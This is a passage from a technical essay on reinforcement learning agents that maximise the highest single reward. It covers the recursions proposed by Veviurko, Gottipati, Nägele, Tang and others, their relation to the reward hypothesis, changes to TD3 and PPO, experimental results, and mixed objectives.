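The y′ before V(s′, y′) is needed, even though the true V(s′, y′) is never smaller than y′, because without it a table full of zeros would also satisfy the equation. Veviurko and colleagues prove that this equation is a contraction too, and that its solution is the expected discounted peak even when chance is involved. They prove the same for the version that picks the best action at each step.

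The other version comes from giving the improvement payments to a standard planner and letting it discount them:

(m₁ − m₀) + γ(m₂ − m₁) + γ²(m₃ − m₂) + …

In this sum, m₁ appears once with weight 1 and once with weight −γ, m₂ appears with weights γ and −γ², and so on. Collecting the terms gives

(1 − γ)(m₁ + γm₂ + γ²m₃ + …) − m₀.

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the discounted sum of improvements is a discounted average of the best reward so far, minus the starting best reward. If the episode ends, the best reward so far keeps its final value in all later terms.

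For the hiker's three routes at γ = 0.7, with m₀ = 0, the scores are:

| Route | Rewards | Discounted peak | Discounted sum of improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 3, 5, 5 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Level | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spike | 0, 9, 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Both versions rank the spike first, but they can rank the other two routes differently. The discounted peak puts the rising route above the level one only if γ is above 0.8, while the sum of improvements does so if γ is above 0.5. The threshold is lower because the sum of improvements also counts the 3 that the hiker has while waiting for the 5, whereas the discounted peak counts only one reward.

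The two versions also differ in when an agent gives up. With γ = 0.99, an agent that already has a 10 gains nothing under the discounted peak from a 20 that is 100 steps away. Under the version that rewards improvements, the 20 still adds 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7. An agent rewarded for improvements always gains something from a higher reward that it can still reach.

The right version depends on what happens to the find. A company that sells its best product so far while its laboratory looks for a better one earns something like the discounted average. A prospector who will sell a single claim, at a price that falls with every month of searching, faces something closer to the discounted peak. Nägele and colleagues work without discounting and describe the extension to discounted problems as straightforward. The mechanics are straightforward, but adding a discount factor to the improvement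 rewards does not give the objective of Gottipati and colleagues or Veviurko and colleagues.

### The cost in extra states

Without discounting, the best so far, m, is always either the starting value or a reward the agent has received. If there are K possible rewards, each original state becomes at most K + 1 new ones. A problem with 10,000 states and 20 possible rewards therefore grows to at most 210,000 states. Many of these never occur. Once m is at least as high as any reward the agent can still receive, the remaining value is 0.

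For the discounted peak, y grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step. The same reward therefore produces a different y depending on how long ago it arrived, so the number of values a planner must track can grow with the length of the episode. To limit that number, the planner can round y or cap it at the highest possible reward, since no later reward can beat a y that high. A neural network used in place of a table needs only one extra input, but it has to learn how the best action changes with that input.

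When actions have no random effects, a planner can avoid the extra states. Wang and colleagues do so for the k-th largest reward in a sequence, where k = 1 gives the peak. They round rewards between 0 and 1 to multiples of a small number ε. For each multiple, they use ordinary backward induction to find the largest number of rewards at or above it that a single path can collect. The highest multiple for which this number is at least k is the best achievable k-th largest reward, to within ε. For 1,000 states, 4 actions, 50 steps and ε = 0.01, this takes on the order of 20 million operations, a trivial amount for a computer.

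The ridge and the forest show why this method does not carry over directly to problems with chance. The ridge is more likely to give a peak of at least 12 (probability 1/2 versus 0), while the forest is more likely to give a peak of at least 7 (probability 1 versus 1/2). The better choice therefore depends on which level is checked, but maximizing the expected peak requires a single policy that balances all the levels.

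Their more general method handles scores that meet three conditions: the order of the rewards doesn't matter, a small percentage change in the rewards barely changes the score, and very small rewards can be ignored. The undiscounted peak meets all three. If the planner can only test the score on one list of rewards at a time, dropping any of these conditions can make planning take impractically long. For example, suppose each of 50 steps offers a reward of ½ or 1, and the score is 1 for one secret sequence and ½ for every other. The planner then has to search for that sequence among 2⁵⁰ possibilities, about a million billion. The discounted peak falls outside their general result because discounting makes the order matter. However, its formula is known, and the nested recursion solves it directly when nothing is random.

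### Who repaired what

Several groups have made mistakes in trying to write a correct equation for the peak. According to Tang and colleagues, Quah and Quek's 2006 method effectively maximises the largest of the expected rewards. This gives 6 for the ridge and 8 for the forest, so the method fails in the same way as the nested recursion. It also undervalues the two coin tosses, which the recursion values correctly.

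Gottipati and colleagues set out to correct that error, but a milder form of it remains in their derivation. One line replaces the future peak inside the maximum with its expected value, which is valid only without chance. Their convergence proof also covers a slightly different equation from the one they train with. In the proof, the averaging over next states happens before the comparison with r:

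max(r, γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]).

This version would give the wrong answer even for the hiker who learns about the fog during the first leg. The error barely affects the convergence result, because the same argument shows that both equations are contractions. It should not matter in the gold-mining grid either, because the moves there were deterministic.

Veviurko and colleagues report that two methods from safety research also work only in deterministic settings. The first, by Fisac and colleagues (2019), handles the worst cost along a trajectory rather than the best reward. The second, by Hsu and colleagues (2021), extends the first to *reach-avoid* problems, in which an agent must reach a target without entering a forbidden region on the way.

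Cui and Yu stated the difficulty in general terms in 2023. According to Veviurko and colleagues, the two proved that replacing the sum with a maximum in the usual update works only in deterministic settings. A solution already existed in control theory, where Kröner, Picarelli and Zidani had studied running maximum costs in stochastic problems in 2018. Veviurko and colleagues credit that work as the inspiration for y.

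| Work | Contribution | Exact under chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Quah and Quek (2006) | First learning rule for the maximum reward | No |
| Fisac and colleagues (2019) | A contraction for the worst cost | No |
| Gottipati and colleagues (2020) | Nested recursion, with a convergence proof | No |
| Wang and colleagues (2020) | Efficient planning for many scores, and limits on it | Not covered |
| Hsu and colleagues (2021) | Extension to reach-avoid problems | No |
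| Cui and Yu (2023) | General analysis of where swapping the sum works | No |
| Veviurko and colleagues (2024) | Best so far in the state, with a discounted peak | Yes |
| Nägele and colleagues (2024) | Payments for changes in any score, without discounting | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues (2025) | One recursive scheme for many scores | Only for a fixed policy |

The last entry concerns Tang and colleagues' scheme, which can store the whole probability distribution of the future peak at each state instead of its average. For a hiker committed to the ridge, the distribution stored at the junction is "12 or 0". The first leg changes this to "12 or 6", which gives the correct average of 9. But the stored distributions are not enough to determine which path to take. At the junction, "12 or 0" is better than "9 or 7" for some hikers and worse for others, depending on the best reward each has received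 so far.

The enlarged state already contains this distribution in another form. For m between 0 and 12, taking the ridge gives an expected final peak of (12 + m)/2, which rises by ½ for each unit of m. That ½ is the probability that the ridge's reward is lower than m. Veviurko and colleagues therefore describe their value functions as inherently distributional and suggest that this might also help with learning.

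### Is every goal a sum of rewards?

The improvement rewards turn a peak-seeking problem into a cumulative one. This bears on Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. If the hypothesis is true, methods for maximising sums are in principle sufficient for any goal.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the claim requires. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. They begin with the four classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

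- *Completeness*: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is preferred.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if they rank options by the expected value of a number, called *utility*, assigned to each history. Ranking options by their expected peak reward satisfies the axioms because the utility of each history is its highest reward.

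The largest expected reward, which Quah and Quek's method effectively maximises, violates independence because a mixture of two equally good options can be worse than either. Suppose one trail gives 10 and then 0, and another gives 0 and then 10. Both score 10. A hiker who tosses a coin to choose between them always gets a 10, but the expected reward on each leg is 5, so the coin toss scores 5. An expected sum always satisfies independence, so no reward function can express this objective, however much history it uses.

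Bowling and colleagues note that any goal meeting the four axioms has a suitable reward if the reward may depend on the entire history. The reward for a step is the utility of the history with that step minus the utility without it. When the goal is the highest peak, this is the amount by which the step raises the best value so far. In general, though, neither the agent nor an observer can calculate such a reward from the latest step alone.

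A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Put the same step t in front of two options A and B. The difference in their utility, u, must then shrink by a factor that depends only on t:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)), with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if it can be expressed as the expected sum of some such reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step.

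The ridge and the forest show that the peak objective violates the axiom. On their own, they have expected peaks of 6 and 8, a difference of −2. After a step with a reward of 6, the expected peaks are 9 and 8, a difference of 1. Going from −2 to 1 requires a factor of −½, which the axiom does not allow. Therefore, no reward based only on the latest step can express the peak objective in every environment.

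No single factor works for every pair of continuations, even when nothing is uncertain. Placing a reward of 6 before a guaranteed 10 or a guaranteed 8 leaves the difference between their peaks at 2, so the factor must be 1. Placing the same 6 before a guaranteed 5 or a guaranteed 3 reduces the difference from 2 to 0, so the factor must be 0. Without chance, though, an earlier reward can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so a planner that chooses the best continuation at every state still reaches the highest possible peak. The nested recursion therefore works in deterministic problems even though the peak is not a sum.

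One of two responses to this failure is to enlarge the state. Bowling and colleagues recommend this for a similar case, in which an agent wants a high total reward but dislikes variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between 0 and 1 for its second reward. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose whichever reward it didn't get the first time, so it must remember the first reward. When the objective is the peak reward, including m in each observation makes the improvement reward depend only on the latest step, and the fifth axiom holds with γ(t) = 1.

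The designer must keep track of m to give the right rewards, but the agent also needs m, or a memory from which it can work m out. Otherwise, the agent receives a correct score at the junction but doesn't know which path will give more reward.

Tang and colleagues instead keep the states and rewards as they are and change how the rewards are combined. They argue that rewards often have a meaning in the task, that redesigning them by hand invites reward hacking, and that a larger state space can make the problem harder to optimise. Their approach also lets someone with one set of rewards compare the policies for the sum, the peak and the minimum without rewriting anything.

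Reward hacking is little concern with improvement rewards. They are not designed by hand, and they give every policy exactly the same score as the peak objective, so they create no new loophole. The larger state is a fair concern, although the peak objective adds only one number to it.

This approach has more difficulty with chance. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one at least as good as every other policy from every state. If the score is the expected peak, the ridge-and-forest example has no such policy on its original states, because the ridge is better from the start and the forest is better from the junction. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the order of averaging and combining rewards can change the result, and they leave a full investigation to future work. Their reply is therefore convincing for deterministic problems, but the exact solution under chance requires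 the agent to remember the best reward so far.

Enlarging the state makes the reward hypothesis easier to satisfy. If the state may contain the whole history, the hypothesis holds for every goal that meets the four classic axioms. These goals then differ in how much the agent must remember. The peak requires one number, the mean requires two (a total and a count), and a score that can't be computed from a short summary may require the full list of rewards.

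## Training an agent on the best reward

Exact planning needs the probability of every outcome and a table entry for every state. A robot arm has too many states for a table, so its controller has to learn from experience, usually with *neural networks*. These are adjustable formulas that can estimate values for states the agent has never visited. Two popular learning methods, TD3 and PPO, need only small changes to seek the highest single reward.

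### What changes in TD3

TD3 (short for "twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient") uses an *actor* network, which chooses an action for each state, and two *critic* networks, which estimate action values. The agent stores its past steps and trains on random samples of them. For each sample it calculates a *target*, the value the critics should have given, and moves their estimates towards it. Under the cumulative objective, the target is

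r + γ × (the lower of the two critics' estimates for the next state).

Taking the lower estimate guards against overestimation. The target depends on the critics' own estimates, which is called *bootstrapping*, so it changes whenever the critics do.

Veviurko and colleagues change four parts of this:

1. The actor and critics receive an extra input, y, the reward that would have to arrive now to match the best so far.
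2. After each reward, the agent calculates y′ = max(r, y)/γ and stores it with the step.
3. The target becomes γ × max(y′, the lower critic estimate for the next state and y′).
4. If a critic's raw estimate is below y, the program replaces it with y, since the final peak can't be lower than the best so far.

Suppose γ = 0.9, y = 0 and the reward is 9. Then y′ is 10, and if the critics' estimate is no higher, the target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is correct. The paper's pseudocode instead uses max(y′, γ × estimate), which gives 10. The two formulas differ by at most about 0.5% at the experiments' γ of 0.995, but the equation is the better choice at lower γ.

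As a side effect, the fourth change stops the critic from learning from samples where its raw estimate is below y, because a small adjustment to the estimate leaves the output unchanged. A critic that underestimates future reward can therefore correct itself only on samples where y is below the raw estimate.

Gottipati and colleagues made a simpler change in 2020. They replaced the plus sign in the target with a maximum, without adding an input, which amounts to training the agent on the nested recursion.

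### What changes in PPO

PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns from trajectories collected with its current policy. Its actor gives a probability for each action, and its critic estimates the value of each state. The *advantage* of an action is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one round.

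To work out how things turned out, PPO looks n steps ahead. Under the cumulative objective, the estimate is the discounted sum of the next n rewards plus the critic's value for the state after them. Under the peak objective it is just

γⁿ V(s, y), with s and y taken n steps later.

The rewards don't appear separately because y already contains the highest of them. PPO averages these estimates over different values of n, then subtracts the critic's original prediction. The parameter λ sets how much the average relies on observed rewards rather than on the critic.

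Take the ridge path from the previous section, which gives 12 or 0 at even odds. For a hiker who always takes it, with γ = 1 and an accurate critic, the advantages are:

| Best so far | Critic's prediction | Advantage after a 12 | Advantage after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | +6 | −6 |
| 6 | 9 | +3 | −3 |
| 8 | 10 | +2 | −2 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the hiker learns nothing from either outcome, because neither can improve on the 12.

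Nägele and colleagues put a layer of software between the agent and the environment. It adds the best reward so far to the state and replaces each new reward with the amount by which it exceeds the previous best, or zero if it doesn't. Any standard implementation of PPO can then train on the result without modification.

The extra input doesn't seem to hinder learning much. Nägele and colleagues compared their method with Cui and Yu's, which changes the update rule but adds no input, on 30 small deterministic grids where the score was the worst reward. The agents with the extra input learned equally fast and finished with slightly better scores on average.

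### A chain of five states

The simplest evidence that the peak can be easier to learn comes from an environment with five states in a row. The agent can move left, move right or stay. Each move into the last state, including staying there, gives a reward of 1. Each move into the middle state gives x, a number between 0 and 1, and every other move gives 0. Veviurko and colleagues treat going to the last state and staying there as the best policy under both objectives.

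They filled in a table of action values by going through every possible move in each round of training. To imitate tasks where an agent rarely reaches the goal, they skipped updates for moves into the last state with probability 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They then counted the rounds until the table gave the best policy. At the higher skip probabilities, the nested recursion needed significantly fewer rounds than the ordinary Bellman equation. (Nothing in this chain is random, so the nested recursion is exact.)

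A calculation with x = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 shows why. Under the sum, staying in the middle state forever is worth 5 and staying in the last state is worth 10, but the table's value for the last state rises gradually, to 1 after the first update, 1.9 after the second and 2.71 after the third. Only after seven updates is it high enough to make leaving the middle worthwhile. This is slow at a skip probability of 0.9, because any given update happens once in ten rounds on average. Under the peak, the first update for a move into the last state gives the final value of 1, and the agent in the middle can then compare 0.9 for leaving with 0.5 for staying.

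### Mazes

The ball mazes described earlier test the same idea with neural networks. One maze has a fixed goal, and the other places the goal at random in one of two spots. Veviurko and colleagues trained both versions of TD3 and PPO with six reward functions:

- a reward only at the goal
- a reward that rises as the straight-line distance to the goal falls
- four rewards based on the number of cells along the shortest path, paid in every cell or only in every second, third or fourth cell

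The goal-only reward gave inconsistent results because the agents rarely found the goal. The straight-line reward led agents into dead ends, especially in the maze with one goal. With the shortest-path rewards, only the peak-seeking agents did well when the rewarded cells were far apart.

The shortest-path reward shrinks by a factor of β for each extra cell of distance. Veviurko and colleagues chose β by testing seven values on the cumulative agents, with ten runs each. They also subtracted 1 from every reward for those agents, because the agents performed better that way. Both choices should favour the cumulative agents.

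The cumulative agents used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, while the peak-seeking agents used 0.995 in TD3 and 0.999 in PPO. Suppose an agent is in a rewarded cell and must take n unrewarded steps to reach the next one, k cells closer to the goal. Ignoring the time limit, the cumulative agent gains by taking those steps only if γⁿ is greater than βᵏ. The same condition applies to the peak-seeking agent, except that n is counted from when it first received the current cell's reward.

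| Method, with a reward in every fourth cell | β | Cumulative agent must arrive within | Peak-seeking agent must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.9 | 41 steps | 84 steps |
| PPO | 0.95 | 20 steps | 205 steps |

If the ball needs 50 steps to cross the gap, a cumulative agent that stays put has learned its objective correctly. With these discount factors, the six reward functions may not all lead to the same optimal policy, although Veviurko and colleagues say they do. The peak-seeking PPO also collected twice as many steps per round and used λ = 1 instead of 0.95. The maze result is therefore weaker evidence than the chain result, and a rerun with matched discount factors would be useful.

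Another version of the maze placed a reward in every third cell and replaced the agent's action with a random one at a set probability. TD3 with y as an input solved it, while TD3 trained on the nested recursion gave very inconsistent results. This comparison supports the theoretical case for tracking the best reward so far.

### A robot arm

Veviurko and colleagues also tried two tasks in which a simulated robot arm with seven joints moves a puck to a target. In Fetch-Push the target is on the platform, and in Fetch-Slide it is out of the arm's reach, so the arm has to strike the puck and let it slide. Each episode lasts 100 steps, and the reward is minus the distance between puck and target.

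Peak-seeking TD3 learned to reach the target in both tasks. The cumulative version failed completely, as others had found in earlier work. The discount factors again differed, but with a γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still keeps 37% of its weight, so discounting is a less convincing explanation for total failure.

An episode counted as a success if the puck reached the target at any point, even if it slid straight across. This criterion suits the peak objective, but it doesn't explain why the cumulative agent hardly ever reached the target. For someone who needs the puck to stop there, the peak-seeking agent may be less useful than its success rate suggests.

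None of the six maze rewards, nor the one for the robot arm, was based on progress toward the goal. If each step's reward were the reduction in distance to the goal, an agent that stayed still would receive no reward, and the cumulative agent would have much less reason to linger.

### Searching for molecules and quantum programs

The first large application came in 2020, when Gottipati and colleagues added their one-line change to an existing TD3-based system for designing molecules. At each step the system picks a type of reaction and a second ingredient, then scores the product. The original and modified systems each trained for 400,000 steps.

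The best single molecules improved only slightly, as an earlier section described. The average over each method's 100 best molecules is less sensitive to one lucky find. These are the predicted activities against three HIV targets:

| Method | Reverse transcriptase | Integrase | CCR5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 7.39 | 6.87 | 8.65 |
| Cumulative | 7.81 | 7.16 | 8.96 |
| Peak-seeking | 7.81 | **7.51** | **9.06** |

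The gain for integrase is larger than the cumulative agent's lead over random search. There is no gain for reverse transcriptase overall, although there is a difference of 0.12 among molecules whose activity predictions should be reliable. On a general measure of drug-likeness, both methods, random search and the catalogue of starting ingredients all scored 0.948. Gottipati and colleagues claim that their method did better on all five rewards and all metrics, but these ties contradict that. The reported spreads measure variation between molecules, not between training runs, so it's hard to tell how much the results would change if the experiment were repeated.

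Nägele and colleagues ran cleaner experiments in 2024, on searches in which an agent repeatedly alters something to lower its cost. Each step's reward is the drop in cost, so the agent is rewarded for progress, and the rewards sum to the total drop from start to finish. The alternative score is the drop from the starting cost to the lowest cost reached at any time. This is the peak of the running total, not of a single reward, so the comparison is between the best result and the last one.

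One task was to simplify ZX-diagrams, which are graphs that represent quantum processes. The agent had 20 steps to remove as many nodes as it could. On average over five runs, both versions of PPO eventually reached the best performance, but the version trained on cumulative reward needed about twice as many training steps.

Other tasks involved writing quantum programs, either to find new error-correcting codes or to prepare particular states of a known code. For each task, Nägele and colleagues trained ten agents per method and averaged the cost improvement over all of training, so both faster learning and better final results raised the average. The peak-seeking average was 0.999 to 1.002 times the cumulative-reward average on the five code-discovery tasks and 1.03 to 1.62 times on the five preparation tasks, with the largest gain on the largest code.

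The settings for these tasks came from work with ordinary PPO, so they give the peak-seeking agent no obvious advantage. It still does better than the cumulative agent, but by less than in the mazes, where it succeeded and the cumulative agent often failed. A smaller gain is roughly what one would expect if part of the maze result came from a reward scheme that rewarded the cumulative agent for staying still.

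### Why the peak can be easier to learn

Veviurko and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. The first is that learning targets stabilize sooner. Once an agent reaches the highest reward it can find, the target is that reward and doesn't depend on any estimate of the future. The chain experiment supports this well because it has no neural networks or exploration, and only the learning target differs.

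It can't be the whole explanation, though. In a small test problem, Nägele and colleagues used REINFORCE, which learns from the observed results of whole trajectories and doesn't bootstrap. The agent had ten steps to move left or right along a line, and had to pass through higher costs to reach the lowest one. The peak-seeking version still learned much faster.

Nägele and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain. They paused training at intervals, ran 1,000 trajectories with the policy held fixed, and calculated each trajectory's *gradient*, the direction in which it would push the policy. Early in training, the peak-seeking gradients varied less from one trajectory to the next, relative to their average size. The average gradients of the two methods also pointed in somewhat different directions. The faster learning therefore seems to come partly from less noise and partly from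 a better direction. The noise is probably lower because what happens after the best point no longer affects the score.

The second explanation is that a peak-seeking agent has no reason to stay at a *local optimum*, a place that is better than its surroundings but not the best available. Veviurko and colleagues' closing list of strengths describes peak-seeking agents as "more prone to getting stuck in local optima", but "more" is probably a slip for "less". The next sentence in the paper gives the reason such agents would leave, and the maze results also support that reading.

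An agent with no reason to stay where it is may still have no reason to leave, so it needs some source of exploration. In the ZX-diagram task, the peak-seeking policy stayed much more random during training, and Nägele and colleagues take this as evidence that it explores better. But the extra randomness could also come from actions taken after the agent has found its best diagram, since those actions don't affect the score and training never makes them less random. Measuring randomness separately before and after the best point would distinguish the two explanations.

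### A comparison from 2025

In 2025, Tang and colleagues used the recursive approach to train agents on several scores, without giving them the best reward so far as an extra input. Besides the robots described earlier, they used PPO to train agents to reach a goal through changing winds, on a map with higher rewards near the centre. The peak-seeking agent favoured paths through high-reward areas, while the one trained on the minimum behaved more cautiously.

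They acknowledge that their PPO does not quite optimise the expected peak, because its policy is random and the method averages before taking the maximum, but they argue that the resulting objective is still meaningful.

They also tested Nägele and colleagues' reward method against their own, on a stock-market simulation that both papers used. The score was the Sharpe ratio, so the experiment compares ways of training on unusual scores in general and doesn't test peak-seeking itself. In the 2024 paper, training on the exact ratio gave a score of 13.3 in the training years, against 10.5 with an older approximation, but the advantage vanished in later years (0.51 against 0.53).

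In Tang and colleagues' test, the payment method averaged 0.48 on later years and the recursive method averaged 1.12. Each method had five runs, with standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.92 respectively, so the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

### How training goes wrong

**Improvements are rare.** If rewards come in random order with no ties, the tenth reward is a new best with probability 1/10 and the hundredth with probability 1/100. The expected number of new bests in 1,000 steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. An agent trained only on improvements over its previous best would receive zero training reward on the other 992 or so steps.

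Nägele and colleagues found that learning was slow at the start in searches with many hundreds of steps. They suspect that an untrained agent mostly raises the cost and so receives zero reward for nearly the whole trajectory. In a training log, this would look like a flat curve with advantages close to zero. They suggest starting with short trajectories and lengthening them as the agent improves.

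**Noise inflates the best reading.** Suppose an agent has taken 100 readings in places with a true reward of 5, with the same unit-sized errors as in the earlier example. Its best reading is about 7.5. If it now finds a place with a true reward of 7, its training reward for one reading there averages about 0.2, although the true reward is 2 higher than before. The agent has little reason to go back. Re-measuring the best states at the end of each episode would reveal the problem, because the recorded peak would keep rising while the re-measured one stayed level.

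The critics' errors cause a similar bias even when the rewards are exact. Suppose the current reward and the true future value are both 5, and a critic's estimate has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average to zero when the target is a sum, but when it is a peak, the target is the larger of 5 and the estimate, so its average is 5.4 instead of the true 5. Taking the lower of two critics with independent errors, as TD3 does, reduces the average to about 5.12.

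If the agent's input leaves out the best reward so far, training can still look stable, because the nested recursion converges even when its values are wrong. One check is to compare the critic's prediction at the start of an episode with the average peak the agent then achieves. For the hiker who gets a 6 and then takes the ridge, the nested recursion predicts 6, while the average peak is 9. A gap like this that persists after long training suggests a problem, although TD3's use of the lower critic can also cause some underestimation.

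**The discount factor is wrong for the reward.** Gottipati and colleagues found that their peak-seeking agent was sensitive to γ and that the best γ was different for each of their rewards. The maze calculation suggests why. A find 10% better than the current best is worth pursuing from at most 9 steps away at γ = 0.99 and at most 95 steps away at γ = 0.999. A reward function with many small improvements therefore needs a higher γ than one with a few large ones, and an agent whose γ is too low stops improving at a mediocre peak even if its critics are accurate.

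## Objectives that mix the peak with another score

Few tasks depend only on the peak. For example, a chemist who will take one molecule to the laboratory still pays for every reaction leading to it. A *mixed objective* has a parameter that moves it between the peak and another score, such as the sum, the mean or the immediate reward.

The main families of objectives give different answers on the hiker's three routes. The rising route gives rewards of 3, 5 and 5, the level route 4, 4 and 4, and the spike 0, 9 and 0. In the table, n is the number of rewards, and the memory column lists what a planner must add to the state when outcomes are uncertain.

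| Family | Score | Ends | Memory | Where the choice switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum and peak | (1 − λ)·sum + λ·peak | λ = 0: sum; λ = 1: peak | Best so far | Rising to spike at λ = 1/2 |
| Mean and peak | (1 − λ)·mean + λ·peak | λ = 0: mean; λ = 1: peak | Best so far, plus total and count if lengths vary | Rising to spike at λ = 1/4 |
| Power sum | (Σ r^p)^(1/p) | p = 1: sum; p → ∞: peak | Running total of r^p | Rising to spike near p = 1.53 |
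| Log-mean-exp | τ·log((1/n) Σ e^(r/τ)) | τ → ∞: mean; τ → 0: peak | Running total of e^(r/τ), plus count if lengths vary | Rising to spike near τ = 7 |
| Top-k sum | Sum of the k largest rewards | k = n: sum; k = 1: peak | The k highest so far | Rising at k = 2, spike at k = 1 |
| Extremal planner | A recursion, given below | α = 0: next reward; α → 1: peak, if nothing is random | Nothing | Level to spike at α = 4/9 |

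### Adding the two scores

With weight λ on the peak, the rising route scores 13 − 8λ and the level route scores 12 − 8λ. The spike scores 9 for any λ, because its sum and its peak are both 9. The rising route therefore has the highest score when λ is below 1/2.

Planning for this mix needs only a small change to the improvement payments. For each reward r, the agent receives (1 − λ)·r + λ·max(0, r − m), where m is the best earlier reward. At the junction where the ridge gives 12 or 0 and the forest gives 9 or 7, a hiker whose best reward so far is 6 can expect 8 − 6λ from the forest and 6 − 3λ from the ridge, so the ridge is better only when λ is above 2/3. For a hiker who arrives with nothing, the forest is better at every λ.

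If the mean replaces the sum, the rising route scores 4.33 + 0.67λ and the spike 3 + 6λ, and the switch moves to λ = 1/4. The hiker's preferences are the same in both cases. For routes of equal length n, a weight λ beside the mean gives the same ranking as a weight μ beside the sum when

μ/(1 − μ) = n × λ/(1 − λ).

A weight of 1/4 on the peak, with the rest on the mean, is equivalent to a weight of 1/2 with the rest on the sum when there are three legs, and to about 0.997 when there are 1,000 steps. A weight of one half therefore doesn't mean that the agent cares equally about the peak and the other score, and nobody can interpret it without knowing how long the episodes are.

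Tang and colleagues tried the discounted sum plus the discounted peak, which ranks trajectories the same way as λ = 1/2. The moon lander behaved much as it did when trained on the sum alone, but flew slightly more aggressively. They attribute the similarity to the task, since reaching a goal raises both scores. The Hopper and Ant robots moved faster and less stably, reaching high peaks but occasionally failing.

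The robot results are a little surprising. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward over a long episode adds up to about 100 times its per-step value, so the peak would contribute only about 1% of the score. Varying rewards would raise that share, but probably not by much for a robot that receives some reward at every step. With four training runs per objective, some of the difference could be due to chance.

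The second score can also be the minimum. On their small grid, Tang and colleagues used the peak minus λ times the range, which equals (1 − λ)·peak + λ·minimum. Among the hiker's routes, the spike route scores highest when λ is below 5/9, and the level route scores highest when λ is above it. The rising route never scores highest on this objective, despite having the highest sum, because neither its peak nor its minimum is the highest available.

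### Raising rewards to a power

The power sum works only for rewards that are zero or positive. At p = 2, the three routes score 7.7, 6.9 and 9, so the spike already scores highest. The rising route and the spike tie where 3^p + 2·5^p = 9^p, near p = 1.53.

In a deterministic problem, this family needs no extra memory. Taking the p-th root does not change which total is largest, so a planner can replace each reward r with r^p and run ordinary backward induction.

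When rewards are random, taking the root can change which choice is best. Without the root, the agent gambles on large rewards even when it has collected nothing so far, like the hiker who preferred the ridge's even chance of 9 or 0 to the forest's certain 6 once the rewards were squared. With the root, an agent facing a single reward is neutral about risk, as a true peak-seeker is, but the planner has to track the running total. A hiker who arrives at the junction with a 6 should take the forest at p = 2 and the ridge at p = 3, while one who arrives with nothing should take the forest at any p.

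For a fixed p, the score can exceed the peak by more in longer episodes. At p = 4, 10,000 rewards of 1 score the same as a single reward of 10. The score lies between the peak and n^(1/p) times the peak, so guaranteeing a score within 1% of the peak over 1,000 steps requires p to be about 694. Raising rewards to that power can cause numerical overflow or underflow, so a designer who wants to be that close to the peak would do better to use the peak itself.

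### Averaging exponentials

Log-mean-exp replaces each reward with e^(r/τ), averages, and then undoes the exponential. The parameter τ, the *temperature*, has the same units as the reward. When τ is large compared with the differences between rewards, the score is approximately

mean + variance/(2τ).

So near the mean end, mixing in some of the peak acts as a bonus for variability. The rising route has a mean of 4.33 and a variance of 0.89, while the spike has a mean of 3 and a variance of 18. The preferred route switches at τ = 6.4 under the approximation and at just under 7 under the exact formula.

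Tang and colleagues tested the opposite preference, using the discounted sum minus the variance as the objective. Their lander stayed in the air until the mission ended, because successful landings and crashes both produce extreme rewards. A bonus for variability would push an agent towards extremes, though log-mean-exp distinguishes good extremes from bad ones better as τ falls.

The score never exceeds the peak and is at most τ·log n below it. At τ = 1, an episode with one reward of 9 and 999 rewards of 0 scores only 2.2, which is 6.8 below its peak.

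Leaving out the division by n gives log-sum-exp, which is among the scores that Tang and colleagues' recursive scheme can handle. It adds τ·log n to every score. This makes no difference between routes of equal length, but at τ = 7 it rewards doubling the length of an episode with an extra 4.9, more than the whole level route is worth per leg. (Researchers also apply log-mean-exp to separate attempts at one task by a language model, which is a different use and comes up in the next section.)

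### Keeping the best few

Wang and colleagues suggest maximizing the sum of the k largest rewards when an agent has limited capacity, such as a collector who can carry only k samples home. With k = 1, the routes score 5, 4 and 9. With k = 2, they score 10, 8 and 9, so the rising route becomes the best.

A designer who finds that jump too abrupt can add a fraction w of the second-largest reward to the largest. The rising route then scores 5 + 5w and the spike scores 9, so the choice switches at w = 0.8.

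If no reward is negative, the planner can store the k highest rewards so far, starting with k zeros, and count only the amount, if any, by which each new reward exceeds the lowest of them. The memory needed grows quickly with k. With 20 possible reward values, each original state becomes at most 21 states for k = 1, 1,771 for k = 3 and 53,130 for k = 5.

For non-negative rewards, power sums, top-k sums and the weighted sum of total and peak are all *symmetric norms*, a class of size measures that ignore the order of the entries. Wang and colleagues give one planning method for the whole class in deterministic problems. A simplified version rounds rewards to 1, ½, ¼ and so on. For each level, it sets all other rewards to zero and finds the path that collects the most rewards at that level. The best-scoring of these paths is a reasonable approximation because at least one level must account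 for a good share of the best possible score.

Their full method can get as close to the optimum as desired, but for an error of 0.1, its running time grows as the number of steps raised to a power roughly in the twenties. Complexity theory counts this as efficient, but it is far too slow to use in practice. For the families in the table, storing the few numbers listed in the memory column takes much less computation.

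### The extremal planner

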